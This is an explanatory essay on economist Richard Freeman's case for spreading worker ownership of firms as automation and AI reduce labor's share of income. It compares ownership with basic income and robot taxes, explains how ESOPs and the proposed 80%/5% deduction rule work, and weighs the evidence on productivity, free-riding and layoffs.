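# Richard Freeman's proposals for worker ownership as a response to automation

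## Why Freeman prefers ownership to higher wages, basic income or robot taxes

Richard Freeman is a Harvard labor economist whose earlier books were about trade unions and what workers want from their jobs. Since the mid-2010s he has argued that workers will gain from automation only if they own part of the machines that replace them.

Freeman made the case for worker ownership briefly in *Who owns the robots rules the world* (IZA World of Labor, 2015) and at more length in *Ownership When AI/Robots Do More of the Work* (2018). He uses "robots" to mean any machine or software, including artificial intelligence, that substitutes well for human work. Google counts, for example, because it reduces the need for reference librarians.

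Capital income is the dividends, profits and share-price gains that people receive from owning assets. The labor share is the part of national income that goes to workers as wages, salaries and benefits. It falls whenever productivity grows faster than real wages. Workers do not necessarily get poorer when this happens, because wages can still rise, but more of the growth goes to owners, who are few. Freeman estimates that the richest 1% of American wealth holders own 35% of all wealth, about three times the share of labor income that goes to the top 1% of earners.

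### From comparative advantage to the three laws

Freeman accepts economists' standard answer to the fear that machines will end human work, which is comparative advantage. Even if robots outdo people at everything, it is more efficient to use robots where their lead is largest and leave the rest to people. In Harvard Magazine's *Harvard economist Richard Freeman on the risks of robotization of the economy*, he gives the example of a robot twice as efficient as a person at driving cars and 50% more efficient at picking blueberries.

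An example with invented numbers shows why the person should pick the berries. Suppose that in an hour a person can make 10 deliveries or pick 10 kilos, and the robot can make 20 deliveries or pick 15 kilos. If the robot drives and the person picks, an hour yields 20 deliveries and 10 kilos. If the robot picks those 10 kilos instead, it needs 40 minutes, which leaves it time for fewer than 7 deliveries. The person makes another 10, so the total is about 17 deliveries, three fewer for the same amount of berries.

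The picker's pay still depends on what the robot costs to rent. Suppose the rent is $15 an hour. The robot picks one and a half times as fast as a person, so no farm has reason to pay a human picker more than $10. (The ceiling for driving would be $7.50, which is why the person picks berries instead.) If the rent falls to $6, the picker's ceiling falls to $4. The picker still has a job, but a lower standard of living. Freeman therefore thinks the main danger is stagnant or falling pay, rather than the mass joblessness that makes headlines.

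He generalizes the point in three "laws of robo-economics", a nod to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. In the version of 2018 they run roughly as follows:

1. Robots become better substitutes for human work over time.
2. Technology lowers the cost of these substitutes, which drives wages down wherever people compete with them.
3. The effect on incomes depends on who owns the technology.

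The first law has a technical meaning. Economists measure how readily firms swap one input for another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. Freeman gives the textbook formula that links it to the demand for labor:

elasticity of labor demand = aη + (1 − a)σ

Here *a* is labor's share of costs and η measures how strongly customers react to the product's price. If *a* is 0.5 and η is 1, a 10% rise in the cost of labor reduces employment by about 7.5% when σ is 0.5 and by about 15% when σ is 2. As robots get better at replacing workers, any gap between the cost of a robot and the cost of a worker affects more jobs.

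Freeman has worded the third law in different ways. *What You Gonna Do When the Robot Does the Job Better* forecasts that a rising share of income will go to robots, and *The Future of Work* forecasts that wages will fall in occupations where robots arrive. Data could refute either forecast. The 2018 wording is conditional and harder to refute, but it is enough to support the policy conclusion.

Freeman has to answer a 1965 result by the economist Herbert Simon, who showed that labor-saving technology raises wages as long as the supply of labor responds less to its price than the supply of capital does. Simon has mostly been right so far. Freeman replies that a machine that substitutes almost perfectly for a person is in effect one more worker, so building such machines adds to the supply of labor and lowers pay. The effect on wages therefore depends on how close to perfect the substitutes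 are.

The evidence Freeman had in 2018 was mixed. He cites Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who found that one more industrial robot per thousand American workers was associated with lower employment and with wages 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points lower. He also cites Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels, who found higher wages and no overall loss of employment across 17 countries. Both studies concern factory robots. His evidence on AI, which is now dated, came from game-playing programs such as AlphaGo and a 2016 survey of 352 machine-learning researchers, whose median forecast was that machines would write high-school essays better and more cheaply than people by 2026.

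### The machine that does your job

In the 2015 article, Freeman illustrates the third law with a thought experiment. He asks whether you would be better or worse off if a machine could do your job and earn exactly what you earn. He gives no figures, so this example assumes that the job pays $50,000, that the machine earns the same after its running costs, and that the best job left for you pays $30,000.

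| | Your pay from work | Machine income you receive | Your total | Income of another owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the machine | $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 | $0 |
| You own the machine and take the new job | $30,000 | $50,000 | $80,000 | $0 |
| Someone else owns the machine | $30,000 | $0 | $30,000 | $50,000 |

If you own the machine, you can also skip the new job and keep $50,000 and your free time. The second and third rows have the same technology and the same combined income, $80,000, and differ only in who owns the machine. You would break even with a 40% stake in the machine, which would bring in $20,000.

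Freeman's experiment assumes that the machine keeps earning your old salary, a weakness he does not dwell on. Under his second law, the cost of such machines falls. Once rivals can buy the same machine cheaply, competition will reduce its earnings, and much of the gain will go to customers or to whoever controls the scarce parts of the technology. In his own story of a taxi driver, in *The Future of Work*, driverless cars push fares down and the money goes to the companies that own the fleet, the software and the sensors. A driver who had bought a single driverless cab might do badly, while one with shares in all three companies would probably do well. So the experiment makes a better case for owning a share of capital in general than for owning the particular machine that replaces you.

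### The labor share in 2026

Freeman wrote in 2015 that the labor share had fallen in 26 of 30 OECD countries between 1990 and 2009. In the United States it has since fallen further. The labor share in nonfarm business was 66.2% in late 1960 and 53.7% in early 2026, according to Phillips's *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026). It fell to a record low of 52.8% the next quarter (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). Pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, a different measure, were 49.6% in the third quarter. According to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

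It is unclear how much AI has contributed to the fall in labor's share of national income. In a speech covered by EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), the Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr dated the start of the decline to 2001, long before the current technology. The economist Joel Prakken points out that the official series does not correct for customs duties, which have surged. After correcting for them, he finds no fall since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

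AI's effect on the job market is also unclear. In a 2024 Paychex podcast, *The Potential for Employee-Owned Businesses in the AI Era*, Freeman expected strong effects on white-collar workers because their work is already done on computers, where AI is easily applied. He also called himself "very agnostic" about the overall outcome. Two accounts from February 2026 describe the labor market without isolating AI's effect. Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026) described scarce job openings and slow wage growth during an investment boom. In *What will artificial intelligence mean for the labor market and the economy*, Barr (2026) said the labor market had slowed through the previous summer and was now stabilizing.

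Freeman's remedy of worker ownership would still help if tariffs or weak unions, rather than automation, explain the falling labor share, because workers with shares would collect part of whatever went to profits.

### Higher wages and redistribution

Workers have historically claimed their share of higher productivity through collective bargaining, but Freeman thinks it is now too weak to secure that share. In the 2015 article he calls unions nearly irrelevant in the private sector of some countries, including the United States. In the podcast he compares the roughly 6% of private-sector workers in unions with the roughly 10% of the workforce in ESOPs, retirement trusts that hold company shares for employees. His formula for labor demand suggests a second reason not to rely on bargaining, which he does not spell out: as robots become better substitutes for workers, each raise a union wins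 puts more jobs at risk.

Freeman still sees a role for labor law. In the Social Europe interview *Why In The Digital Economy Workers Should Own More Company Shares*, he listed three priorities for policymakers, with wider worker ownership first and tighter rules on contracts that guarantee no hours third.

In 2015, Freeman argued against relying on governments to tax the owners and pay the workers, because he didn't expect them to do it. Tight budgets and ageing populations limit what most welfare states can do, and lenders to Europe's indebted countries were demanding cuts to social benefits. He acknowledged that change could come suddenly, since "big changes almost always come in short, sharp spurts", but he saw no such change coming.

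Freeman's objection rests partly on suspicion of the state. In the Social Europe interview, he calls it "very dangerous" for a government either to own businesses or to redistribute income through "huge taxes". He reasons that when a state that owns a great deal makes a mistake, it harms everyone, while a private owner's mistake stays small. He grants that several competing public funds could be part of the solution. Readers who do not share his suspicion of the state have less reason to prefer ownership to transfers.

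### Basic income and the polls

Freeman bases his case against a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone with no work or income test, on two pieces of evidence. In a 2017 Gallup poll, 52% of Americans opposed such a program as a way to help people who lose their jobs to AI and 48% supported it, with Republicans strongly against and Democrats in favor. In 2018, Finland decided to end its trial of a basic income, which Freeman took as a sign that the policy "may be an unrealistic path for the US".

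Later evidence does not support the idea that basic income failed in Finland. The trial ran for the full two years planned, and the government decided in 2018 not to extend it. Kela, the Finnish social insurance agency, published the final evaluation in 2020. Recipients had worked about six days more than the comparison group in the year studied, and they reported better well-being. A change to unemployment benefits during the second year makes the employment result harder to interpret, and because every recipient had started out unemployed, the trial could not show what a payment to the whole population would do.

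American opinion changed little over the next few years. In a 2020 Pew Research Center survey, 54% opposed a federal payment of $1,000 a month to every adult and 45% supported it.

Employee ownership polls far better than basic income. Freeman cites a 2016 survey published by the National Center for Employee Ownership and reports net support, the percentage in favor minus the percentage opposed. The general idea of companies "being owned by their employees" had net support of 72 points among Democrats and 39 among Republicans. A law to make such ownership easier had net support of 66 and 31 points. Only very conservative respondents opposed the law on balance, by 9 points. Gallup's result for basic income is minus 4 on the same scale.

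Freeman distrusts the wording of the poll questions, with good reason. The first question included workers' share in the company's success but omitted their share in its failures. The second named no actual bill, existing tax break or alternative use of the money. He also concedes that differences in sampling and wording make any comparison with Gallup less reliable. Enthusiasm was lower on a third question, which did mention a price, with 52% saying they would not pay more for a product from an employee-owned firm. Freeman sees a problem even there, because people will accept a 10% premium more readily on a $5 item than on a $50,000 one. The polls show that Americans like the idea of employee ownership, but they provide little evidence of how much people would give up for it.

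### A tax on robots

Freeman does not discuss a robot tax in his articles of 2015, 2016 and 2018. He does not bring it up in Marketplace's *Robot-Proof Jobs 3* (2017) either, though that radio program has a chapter on the tax and a later one in which he is interviewed about ownership. His closest remark is that "fighting the machines makes little sense".

The best-known proposal for a robot tax came from Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft. In *Bill Gates*, the journalist Kevin Delaney reports his argument that a factory worker pays income and social security tax on $50,000 worth of work, so a robot that takes over the work should be taxed at a similar level. The money could pay for care of the elderly, smaller school classes and help for children with special needs. Gates was also willing to let the tax slow automation somewhat, to give the hardest-hit communities time to adjust.

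Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, agreed that governments should spend more on education and retraining, and was open to public jobs programs and wage subsidies, but he rejected a robot tax. Route Fifty's *Bill Gates' Idea for a Robot Tax Called 'Extremely Misguided'* summarizes the objection that nobody can clearly separate robots from other technology that replaces labor, such as word processors and check-in kiosks. It also includes the objection that innovators capture only a small part of the benefit they create, which is as good an argument for a subsidy as for a tax. On Marketplace, Summers added that it is better to increase total wealth first and then divide it fairly, and that if only one country taxed robots, it would lose ground to its competitors.

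In later research, reported in Progressive Charlestown's *Should robots pay taxes* (2022), MIT economists concluded that the best policy includes a small tax on robots. Brookings' *Tax not the robots* warns that a tax could slow employment growth where robots complement workers, as they seem to in Japanese nursing homes.

Freeman's position on a robot tax can only be inferred. By his third law, the tax would change how many machines firms buy and how fast, but not who owns them. It would also fall on workers who had followed his advice. If a worker owns the machine in the table that earns $50,000, a 20% tax on those earnings costs the worker $10,000. Freeman would presumably agree with Summers about slowing innovation, but he expects governments not to deliver Summers's second step, which is to redistribute the gains afterwards. A robot tax could still be combined with wider ownership, since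 a government could spend the proceeds on shares for its citizens.

### Ownership needs votes too

Much of Freeman's case against transfers is a forecast about politics that also applies to his own proposal. Governments encourage employee ownership mainly through tax breaks, which cost revenue and need a majority to pass. Freeman complains in the podcast that the US government cut the tax benefits of ESOPs under President Clinton to reduce the deficit. If tight budgets rule out a basic income, they should also make subsidies for share ownership harder to fund.

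Freeman replies that ownership appeals across parties. On Paychex he calls it the one economic policy on which Democrats and Republicans have traditionally agreed, and names Ronald Reagan as a great enthusiast. *Don't Rage Against the Machines*, from the conservative think tank American Compass, recently took up his 2015 proposal by name. A 2026 opinion article in Time called for an "ownership economy" and cited both ESOPs and Trump Accounts, the government-seeded investment accounts for children.

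The reply is only partly convincing, because by Freeman's own account the ESOP share of the workforce has stayed at about 10% for 30 years, under governments of both parties, and he admits he does not know why. Politicians may all approve of worker ownership and still never fund it. The small size of ownership subsidies may also explain why they pass more easily than a basic income. If so, a program large enough to offset a real fall in wages could meet the same resistance as a basic income.

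In 2018 Freeman also urged governments to experiment while firms still need people to bring in the new machines, and before income and wealth become even more concentrated.

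## How to spread ownership and profits inside firms

Freeman uses "ownership" broadly. In the 2018 paper, it covers both shares that carry a vote and a right to part of the income from capital without a right to the capital itself. Employees with an ESOP or a share purchase plan hold shares, while profit sharing and gain sharing tie part of employees' pay to the performance of the firm or their group without giving them shares. A stock option gives its holder no ownership until they use it to buy shares.

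The table combines Freeman's account with the one in *Having a Stake*, a 2016 paper about inequality rather than automation. Freeman wrote it with Joseph Blasi and Douglas Kruse of Rutgers University, his regular co-authors on worker ownership.

| Instrument | What the worker gets | Who pays for it | When it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESOP | Shares in a retirement account | The company | Usually on leaving or retiring |
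| Share purchase plan | Shares at a discount, typically 10–15% | The worker, apart from the discount | Through dividends, or when the worker sells |
| Stock option | The right to buy shares later at a price fixed now | The company and its other shareholders | When the share price is above the fixed price |
| Profit sharing | Part of the firm's profits, in cash or in a retirement account | The company | Usually once a year, if there are profits |
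| Gain sharing | A bonus when a group meets a target such as lower costs | The company | When the group meets the target |

A stock option to buy a share at $20 is worth $10 if the share price reaches $30, and nothing if the price stays below $20. Many workers cash in their options quickly, so Freeman calls this ownership "contingent and often fleeting". Profit sharing at Southwest Airlines paid employees $620 million for 2015, which added 15% to their wages and salaries. Gain sharing is tied to a target other than profit, so it can pay out even in a year when the firm loses money.

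Profit sharing and gain sharing are more common than employee stock ownership. In a 2014 survey that Blasi and colleagues cite, 38.5% of American employees received profit sharing and 25.3% gain sharing, while 19.5% owned stock in their company and 7.2% held options. France requires profit sharing, while British tax law favors share purchases and American tax law favors ESOPs.

For a worker whose job may be automated, the important difference between these plans is what happens when the job ends. Profit sharing stops, but a worker who bought shares through a purchase plan can keep them for years. Ownership through an ESOP is less durable, because a private company normally buys back the shares of people who leave. A worker whose account has vested leaves with savings but no longer has a claim on the profits from the machines.

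### An ESOP step by step

The lawyer and investment banker Louis Kelso devised the employee stock ownership plan (ESOP), and Senator Russell Long wrote it into the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), the main US law on workplace pensions. In the 1920s, employees had often bought company shares with their own wages or savings, which was risky. Kelso's plan bought the shares with borrowed money instead.

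Suppose that the owner of a company with 100 employees wants to retire and that the company is worth $10 million. With these invented figures, a sale to the employees works as follows:

1. The company sets up a trust for its employees.
2. The trust borrows $10 million, with the company's backing, and buys the owner's shares.
3. Each year for ten years, the company pays the trust $1 million plus interest, and the trust uses the money to repay the lender.
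4. As the debt shrinks, the trust moves a tenth of the shares each year into employees' individual accounts, usually in proportion to their pay.
5. Employees receive the value of their accounts after they leave or retire.

If the company is still worth $10 million after ten years and nobody has left, the average account holds $100,000. The employees have put in no money of their own. They can vote on major decisions, but a trustee holds the shares on their behalf.

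A company can deduct the interest on an ordinary loan from its taxable profit, but not the repayment of principal. With an ESOP it can deduct both, because its payments count as contributions to a retirement plan. At the current corporate tax rate of 21%, deducting the $10 million in principal saves the company $2.1 million in tax.

Section 1042 of the tax code gives the owner a reason to sell to the employees rather than to a competitor. The owner can postpone the tax on the gain if the trust holds at least 30% of the company after the sale and the owner reinvests the proceeds in the shares or bonds of other American companies. At a federal rate of 20%, an owner who had built the firm from nothing would otherwise owe about $2 million on the $10 million. The tax is due when the owner sells the new investments, but it is never due if the owner keeps them until death.

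Only owners of C corporations, which pay corporate income tax themselves, can now use this deferral. Many small companies are S corporations, whose shareholders pay the tax instead. An ESOP is exempt from that tax, so an S corporation owned entirely by its ESOP pays no federal income tax on its profits, and employees pay only when they draw on their accounts. SECURE 2.0, a 2022 retirement law, extends section 1042 to owners of S corporations from 2028, but only for 10% of the gain. If the company in the example were an S corporation, its owner could then defer about $200,000 of tax.

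Congress used to offer more tax incentives for ESOPs. From 1984, lenders could deduct half of the interest they earned on ESOP loans, and they passed part of the saving on to companies by charging lower interest. Large publicly traded companies set up ESOPs in response. The incentive ended under President George H. W. Bush, and ESOPs in such companies declined. In 2018 Freeman attributed the stalled growth of ESOPs to cuts in their tax benefits, but by 2024 he was less sure of the cause.

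### The 80%/5% deduction rule

Freeman's most detailed proposal would change an existing tax break rather than add one. Freeman, Blasi and Kruse (2011) proposed it in *Inclusive Capitalism for the American Workforce* as a remedy for stagnant wages and inequality, without mentioning robots.

Companies can deduct bonuses and share awards from their taxable profit, so the government in effect pays part of the cost. The authors wanted to keep this deduction only for broad-based plans, which they defined by two conditions:

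- All full-time employees take part.
- The bottom 80% of employees by salary receive at least as much in total as the top 5%.

A company could still reward only its executives, but it would lose the deduction. Congress has set comparable tests for company pensions since 1942. The rule would cover cash bonuses, long-term incentive plans, stock options and grants of shares. Inspectors would add all of a firm's plans together, so that it could not hide a generous executive plan behind a modest general one. Firms could leave out part-timers, people on probation and recent hires, and the rule would ignore purely individual rewards such as sales commissions. Small businesses and start-ups would be exempt. The authors wrote that there was "nothing holy" about the exact percentages. To reduce risk, they also suggested limiting how much company stock workers could buy with their own retirement savings.

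A hypothetical firm has 10,000 full-time employees and $100 million of incentive pay, of which $70 million goes to the top 5% and $10 million to the bottom 80%. This split fails the test, so the firm loses the deduction, which costs it $21 million at a tax rate of 21%. The table compares this split with two that pass. Amounts are in millions of dollars, and the last column counts each deductible dollar as costing the firm 79 cents.

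| | Top 5% | Next 15% | Bottom 80% | Passes? | Cost after tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present split | 70 | 20 | 10 | No | 100 |
| Same total, new split | 40 | 20 | 40 | Yes | 79 |
| Top bonuses unchanged | 70 | 20 | 70 | Yes | 126.4 |

With the new split, the 8,000 people in the bottom group receive an average of $5,000, up from $1,250. The 500 at the top still average $80,000. Because the rule compares totals, it allows the average payment at the top to be 16 times the average at the bottom.

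Some firms would rather pay the tax because the new split, which saves the company $21 million, costs its best-paid people $30 million, and some of them will have a say in the decision. If the firm leaves their bonuses alone and raises everyone else's to match, it spends $26.4 million more than it would by failing the test. That makes sense only if the extra bonuses raise productivity or replace wage increases. The penalty was larger at the time of the proposal, when the corporate tax rate was 35% and the same firm would have lost $35 million.

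Freeman and colleagues accepted that some firms would keep their narrow plans, but argued that the government would then at least stop subsidizing a few highly paid people. They thought Google and Cisco would qualify with little change, and judged from public filings that IBM, Target and FedEx probably had narrow plans. They did not estimate how many firms would widen their plans.

They also admitted that firms might cheat by relabeling ordinary wages as profit sharing. The firm in the example could reclassify $7,500 of wages for each of its 8,000 lower-paid employees. This would add $60 million to the bottom group's total and let the firm pass without cutting executive bonuses or paying anyone more.

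The authors replied that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, already judges whether managers' salaries in private firms are reasonable, and could learn to recognize sham profit sharing too. If cheating became a major problem, they would add a strong penalty. But detecting wages relabeled as profit sharing is harder than judging salaries. An inspector can compare a salary with what other firms pay for similar work, but detecting relabeling requires knowing what wages the firm would have paid without the rule. A "profit share" that never changes with profits would be easy to spot. It would be much harder to catch a firm that held back raises for several years and then paid the difference as genuine profit sharing, which would leave its workers with risky pay in place of safe pay.

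In his Pacific Standard article *Who Owns the Robot in Your Future Work Life?*, Freeman proposed the deduction rule as a response to robots, alongside larger tax benefits for ESOPs and a preference in public contracts. This version would give the deduction only to programs that cover all employees, as with company health and retirement plans, but it omits the comparison between the top 5% and the bottom 80%. Without that comparison, a firm could qualify by giving each ordinary employee $10 and its executives millions. The short version of the rule in *Why Spreading Profits and Capital Ownership is the Best Way*, a Scholars Strategy Network policy brief by the same three authors, has the same gap.

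Even the full rule has a weakness as a response to automation, because it counts only the people still on the payroll. A retailer that automates its warehouses and keeps its engineers would pass the test more easily, since the bottom 80% of its remaining staff would be better paid and more likely to already receive bonuses.

### Section 162(m) since 2017

The 2011 proposal targeted section 162(m) of the tax code. Since 1993 this section has stopped listed companies from deducting more than $1 million a year in pay for each of their top executives, but it originally exempted pay linked to performance, so companies could deduct bonuses and stock options of any size. Blasi and colleagues estimated that this exemption cost the government $5–10 billion a year over two decades. Tax breaks for ESOPs cost about $1 billion a year.

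The Tax Cuts and Jobs Act of 2017 abolished the exception starting in 2018, but kept it for contracts already binding on November 2, 2017. A listed company can now deduct no more than $1 million a year in pay of any form for each of its chief executive, chief financial officer and three other highest-paid officers. Anyone who has been in this group at any time since 2017 remains subject to the cap permanently. A 2021 law extends the cap to the next five highest-paid employees for tax years that begin after 2026.

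Incentive pay for everyone else is still deductible, however few people the plan covers, and the cap does not apply to most private companies. In the example, the cap applies to only a handful of the 500 people in the top 5%. If $20 million of their bonuses is already above the cap, failing the 2011 test would cost the firm 21% of the other $80 million, or $16.8 million, so the proposal would still have some effect.

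Congress removed much of the subsidy the authors objected to but did not create the incentive they wanted. The cap on executive pay is the same whether a company gives shares to every employee or only to its directors.

### The other levers by late 2026

Freeman and his co-authors also proposed larger tax benefits for ESOPs, preference in public contracts, state information centers, a White House office and, in the 2018 paper, lighter regulation. Governments have mostly adopted the cheaper measures. The main new federal tax benefit, a partial deferral for owners of S corporations, has not started yet. In September 2026 New Jersey passed a law that gives its economic development authority new tools to finance employee ownership, according to *New Jersey Enacts Comprehensive Employee Ownership Finance Legislation* (2026) by the Lafayette Square Institute, which helped design the law.

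Blasi and colleagues wanted public contracting to give a small preference to any firm above a minimum level of employee ownership or profit sharing. They also wanted businesses that already get a preference for being owned by women, veterans or members of minorities to keep it when their employees take over. The nearest federal measure is a pilot program at the Defense Department. Under the defense authorization act for fiscal 2022, the department can award a follow-on contract without competition to a company wholly owned by an ESOP. This helps only firms that are already wholly employee-owned and already hold a contract.

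State information centers have made more progress. They would show owners how to sell to their employees and help employee-owned firms run well, much as the agricultural extension service has taught American farmers better methods since the 19th century. In 2018 Congress passed the Main Street Employee Ownership Act, which gave the Small Business Administration a larger part in setting up ESOPs (PLANADVISER, *Bill to Help Companies Establish ESOPs Signed by President*). SECURE 2.0 then created an Employee Ownership Initiative at the Labor Department to support state programs. The initiative received its first grant money only in February 2026: $2 million, or $40,000 per state if divided equally (The ESOP Association, *Advocacy Timeline*, 2026).

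The White House office was supposed to coordinate policy across the government and catch laws that would accidentally harm employee ownership. The closest existing body is the Labor Department's Division of Employee Ownership. A bill before Congress would add an Advocate for Employee Ownership at the department. The Senate passed it in October 2025, but the ESOP industry was still asking members of Congress to cosponsor it in May 2026 (*Legislative Opportunities to Protect and Enhance ESOPs*, 2026).

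The largest recent change concerns regulation of the price an ESOP pays for its shares. Most ESOP companies are private, so their shares have no market price. ERISA forbids the trust from paying more than "adequate consideration", a fair value that the trustee determines in good faith. In 1988 the Labor Department proposed a rule for determining this value but never completed it (Poindexter, 2026, *The Retire Through Ownership Act and the ESOP ERISA Bond*). Courts developed their own standard, which required trustees to understand an appraisal and question its assumptions. In *Brundle v. Wilmington Trust* (2019), a federal appeals court upheld a judgment against a trustee that had relied on an appraisal without properly examining the managers' forecasts, among other things. The ESOP Association (2026) said in April that this uncertainty affected the growth of ESOPs more than any other issue.

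Congress responded with the Retire through Ownership Act, which passed the House 401 to 14 (Almazora, *Bipartisan bill clarifying ESOP stock rules sails through House*, 2026). The act became law on October 15, 2026, and lets trustees rely in good faith on an independent appraisal that follows the IRS's long-established method for valuing private shares. Poindexter, who writes for an insurance business, warns trustees that their general duties under ERISA have not changed and that workers can still sue over a careless process. The Labor Department also plans fewer lawsuits and investigations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Benefits Regulator's ESOP Shift Heralds New Grants, Fewer Probes* (2026).

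Lighter regulation should encourage more owners to sell to their employees, but the old rules also protected workers. If a trust pays $12 million for a company worth $10 million, the seller gains $2 million and the company takes on $2 million of extra debt. It has to repay that debt from profits that would otherwise have increased the value of the employees' shares. Freeman had suggested easing some rules to cut the administrative burden of ESOPs. A government could do that without relaxing its checks on the price a trust pays.

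## How to judge whether employee ownership works and what it risks

Freeman's main economic argument for employee ownership is that it raises productivity. If workers with a stake produce more, the extra output can pay for what they receive, so other shareholders need not lose. Freeman and colleagues cite a review of 129 studies, of which two thirds reported favorable effects and a tenth reported negative ones. This count does not show how large the effects are or whether ownership caused them.

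### Productivity

Peterson and Luthans (2006) ran the cleanest test, a field experiment in 21 fast-food outlets with the same owner. They randomly assigned profit sharing to three outlets and non-financial incentives (recognition and feedback) to six, and kept the other 12 as controls. Compared with the controls, the profit-sharing outlets had higher profits and productivity and lower staff turnover. Profit sharing also worked faster than the non-financial incentives and reduced turnover more in the long run. Because assignment was random, better-run outlets could not select themselves into the scheme. But with only three profit-sharing outlets, one unusually good manager could shift the average, and the workers received a share of profits rather than stock.

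The consultancy Oxera studied share schemes for the British government in 2007, using confidential data on firms' sales and value added. It estimated that tax-advantaged schemes raise productivity by 2.5% in the long run, though the effect varied by sector and type of plan. Some of its calculations compared each firm before and after it introduced a scheme. This controls for permanent differences between firms, but not for other changes that happen at the same time, such as the arrival of a better chief executive.

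Freeman's broadest evidence is a 2016 meta-analysis by O'Boyle and colleagues, who pooled 102 samples covering 56,984 firms. They found an average correlation of 0.04 between employee ownership and firm performance. Squaring that correlation shows that employee ownership accounts for 0.16% of the variation in performance. If half of all firms had employee ownership and half performed well, a correlation of 0.04 would mean that 52% of the employee-owned firms performed well, against 48% of the others.

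A correlation this weak can still be consistent with a worthwhile gain, because firms differ so much for other reasons. If half of firms have employee ownership, a correlation of 0.04 corresponds to a gap of about 0.08 standard deviations between firms with it and firms without it. If one standard deviation of productivity were 50% (an invented figure), the gap would be 4%. The meta-analysis is therefore compatible with Oxera's estimate. Freeman reports that O'Boyle and colleagues also found an effect of similar size in firms that had switched to employee ownership.

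A recent American estimate is larger. Kurtulus, Hoyt and colleagues (2026), in *Employee Share Ownership, Management Practices, and Labor Productivity*, used census data to compare 6,200 manufacturing plants in ESOP companies with 37,800 other plants. They estimate that adopting an ESOP between 2010 and 2015 raised output per hour by 5.6–6.7%, after allowing for capital, materials, union status and management practices. For plants that also had broad group bonuses, the estimated increase was about 13%. Freeman, Blasi and Kruse co-wrote the paper, so it is not an independent check on their earlier work.

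They also estimate that an extra $100,000 of ESOP assets per employee raises productivity by about 26%. ESOP assets consist largely of company shares, which gain value when a firm becomes more productive, so some of the causation may run the other way. The team used a statistical method meant to isolate cause, but the estimate is so large that it is still hard to take at face value.

### Firms that did not choose to share

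Almost all of this evidence comes from firms that chose to share ownership or profits. Freeman concedes that the firms with most to gain probably adopted ownership early, with little tax help, and that firms drawn in by larger tax breaks may gain less. He also expects the measured gains to shrink as ownership spreads. His deduction rule is meant to persuade firms that have so far chosen not to share, so its benefits may be smaller than this evidence suggests.

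Nimier-David, Sraer and Thesmar (2023) provide an independent test. *The Effects of Mandatory Profit-Sharing on Workers and Firms* studies a change in France's law on compulsory profit sharing. From 1967, firms with more than 100 employees had to share part of their excess profits, broadly those above a normal return on capital. On average, firms with such profits pay 10.5% of their pre-tax income to workers. Before 1990, an unusual number of firms stayed just below 100 employees, which suggests that their owners saw the requirement as a cost. In 1990 the government lowered the threshold to 50 employees, and the cluster just below 100 disappeared.

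Nimier-David and colleagues compared firms that the reform newly covered with firms whose obligations did not change. Profit sharing raised the labor share in the newly covered firms by 1.8 percentage points and had no significant effect on productivity or investment. In a hypothetical firm with 75 employees and €5 million of value added, 1.8 points is €90,000 a year, or €1,200 per employee. Total pay rose for low-skilled workers but did not change for high-skilled workers, whose other pay presumably grew more slowly to offset the profit share.

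The French evidence weakens the claim that sharing pays for itself, at least when the law requires it. But it supports the claim that sharing can move income from owners to workers without driving away investment, and that claim matters more for automation. The evidence is about profit sharing, though, and requiring companies to give workers shares could have different effects.

### Free-riding

Economists have long doubted that a small stake can motivate anyone in a large firm. If 1,000 people own a company equally, an employee whose extra work adds $1,000 to profits receives $1 of it. Each of them would do better to take it easy and share the profits from everyone else's work.

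Freeman replies that workers monitor one another. Freeman, Blasi and Kruse (2010) describe the evidence, a survey of about 41,000 workers at 14 companies, in their introduction to *Shared Capitalism at Work*. Most workers had a good idea of how hard their colleagues worked. Those with a larger stake were more likely to say they would act against shirking, for example by talking to the colleague or a supervisor. Many gave the reason that "poor performance will cost me and other employees in bonus or stock value", according to Blasi and colleagues. Workers with larger stakes also said they were more willing to work hard and less likely to leave.

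The 14 companies were not a representative sample. About 90% of the workers surveyed were at five large multinationals in which employees owned a minority of the stock. All 14 companies had some form of sharing, so the survey mainly compares workers who had larger stakes with workers who had smaller ones. It also recorded what people said they would do rather than their actual behavior.

Monitoring also has a free-rider problem. Confronting a colleague is unpleasant, and the person who does it still gets only a thousandth of the benefit, so self-interest alone cannot explain why workers would do it. Blasi and colleagues draw on the economist George Akerlof's idea of "gift exchange", in which workers who receive something on top of normal pay return the favor with extra effort.

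This goodwill depends on how a company treats its staff. The same researchers found that group incentives work best alongside training, job security and a say in decisions. Where managers supervised closely and offered none of these, workers with a stake could be less satisfied and more inclined to leave, perhaps because they saw the plan as a way to shift risk onto them. On average, employees seem to like ESOPs. IZA's *Employee Stock Ownership Plans Boost Job Satisfaction in U.S. Manufacturing Sector* describes an analysis of nearly 200,000 Glassdoor reviews, in which workers at ESOP manufacturers were more satisfied than those at conventional ones.

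Both the objection and the reply concern human effort, which matters less as machines do more of the work.

### Layoffs

Freeman also argues that employee ownership protects jobs. In the General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults, the layoff rate was 2.3% for employee owners and 9.9% for workers in firms without employee ownership. These are averages for 2002, 2006, 2010 and 2014.

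The gap could be this large even if ownership had no effect. Suppose every firm lays off 2% of its long-serving staff and 15% of its recent hires each year. If 95% of employee owners are long-serving but only half of other workers are, firms will lay off about 2.7% of owners and 8.5% of other workers. Long-serving workers are more likely to own shares because plans often have waiting periods and shares accumulate over time.

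The gap may be widened further because people report layoffs over the past year but ownership only in their current firm. A worker who lost a job at an employee-owned company in March and joined a conventional one in June would be counted as a laid-off non-owner. Employee-owned firms may also be in steadier industries or have better managers.

Comparisons between similar firms are more convincing. Blasi and colleagues report that firms with employee stock ownership cut fewer jobs and were more likely to survive than similar firms without it, both in the Great Recession and in the recession before it. Freeman and colleagues found no clear pattern in research on profit sharing and job stability.

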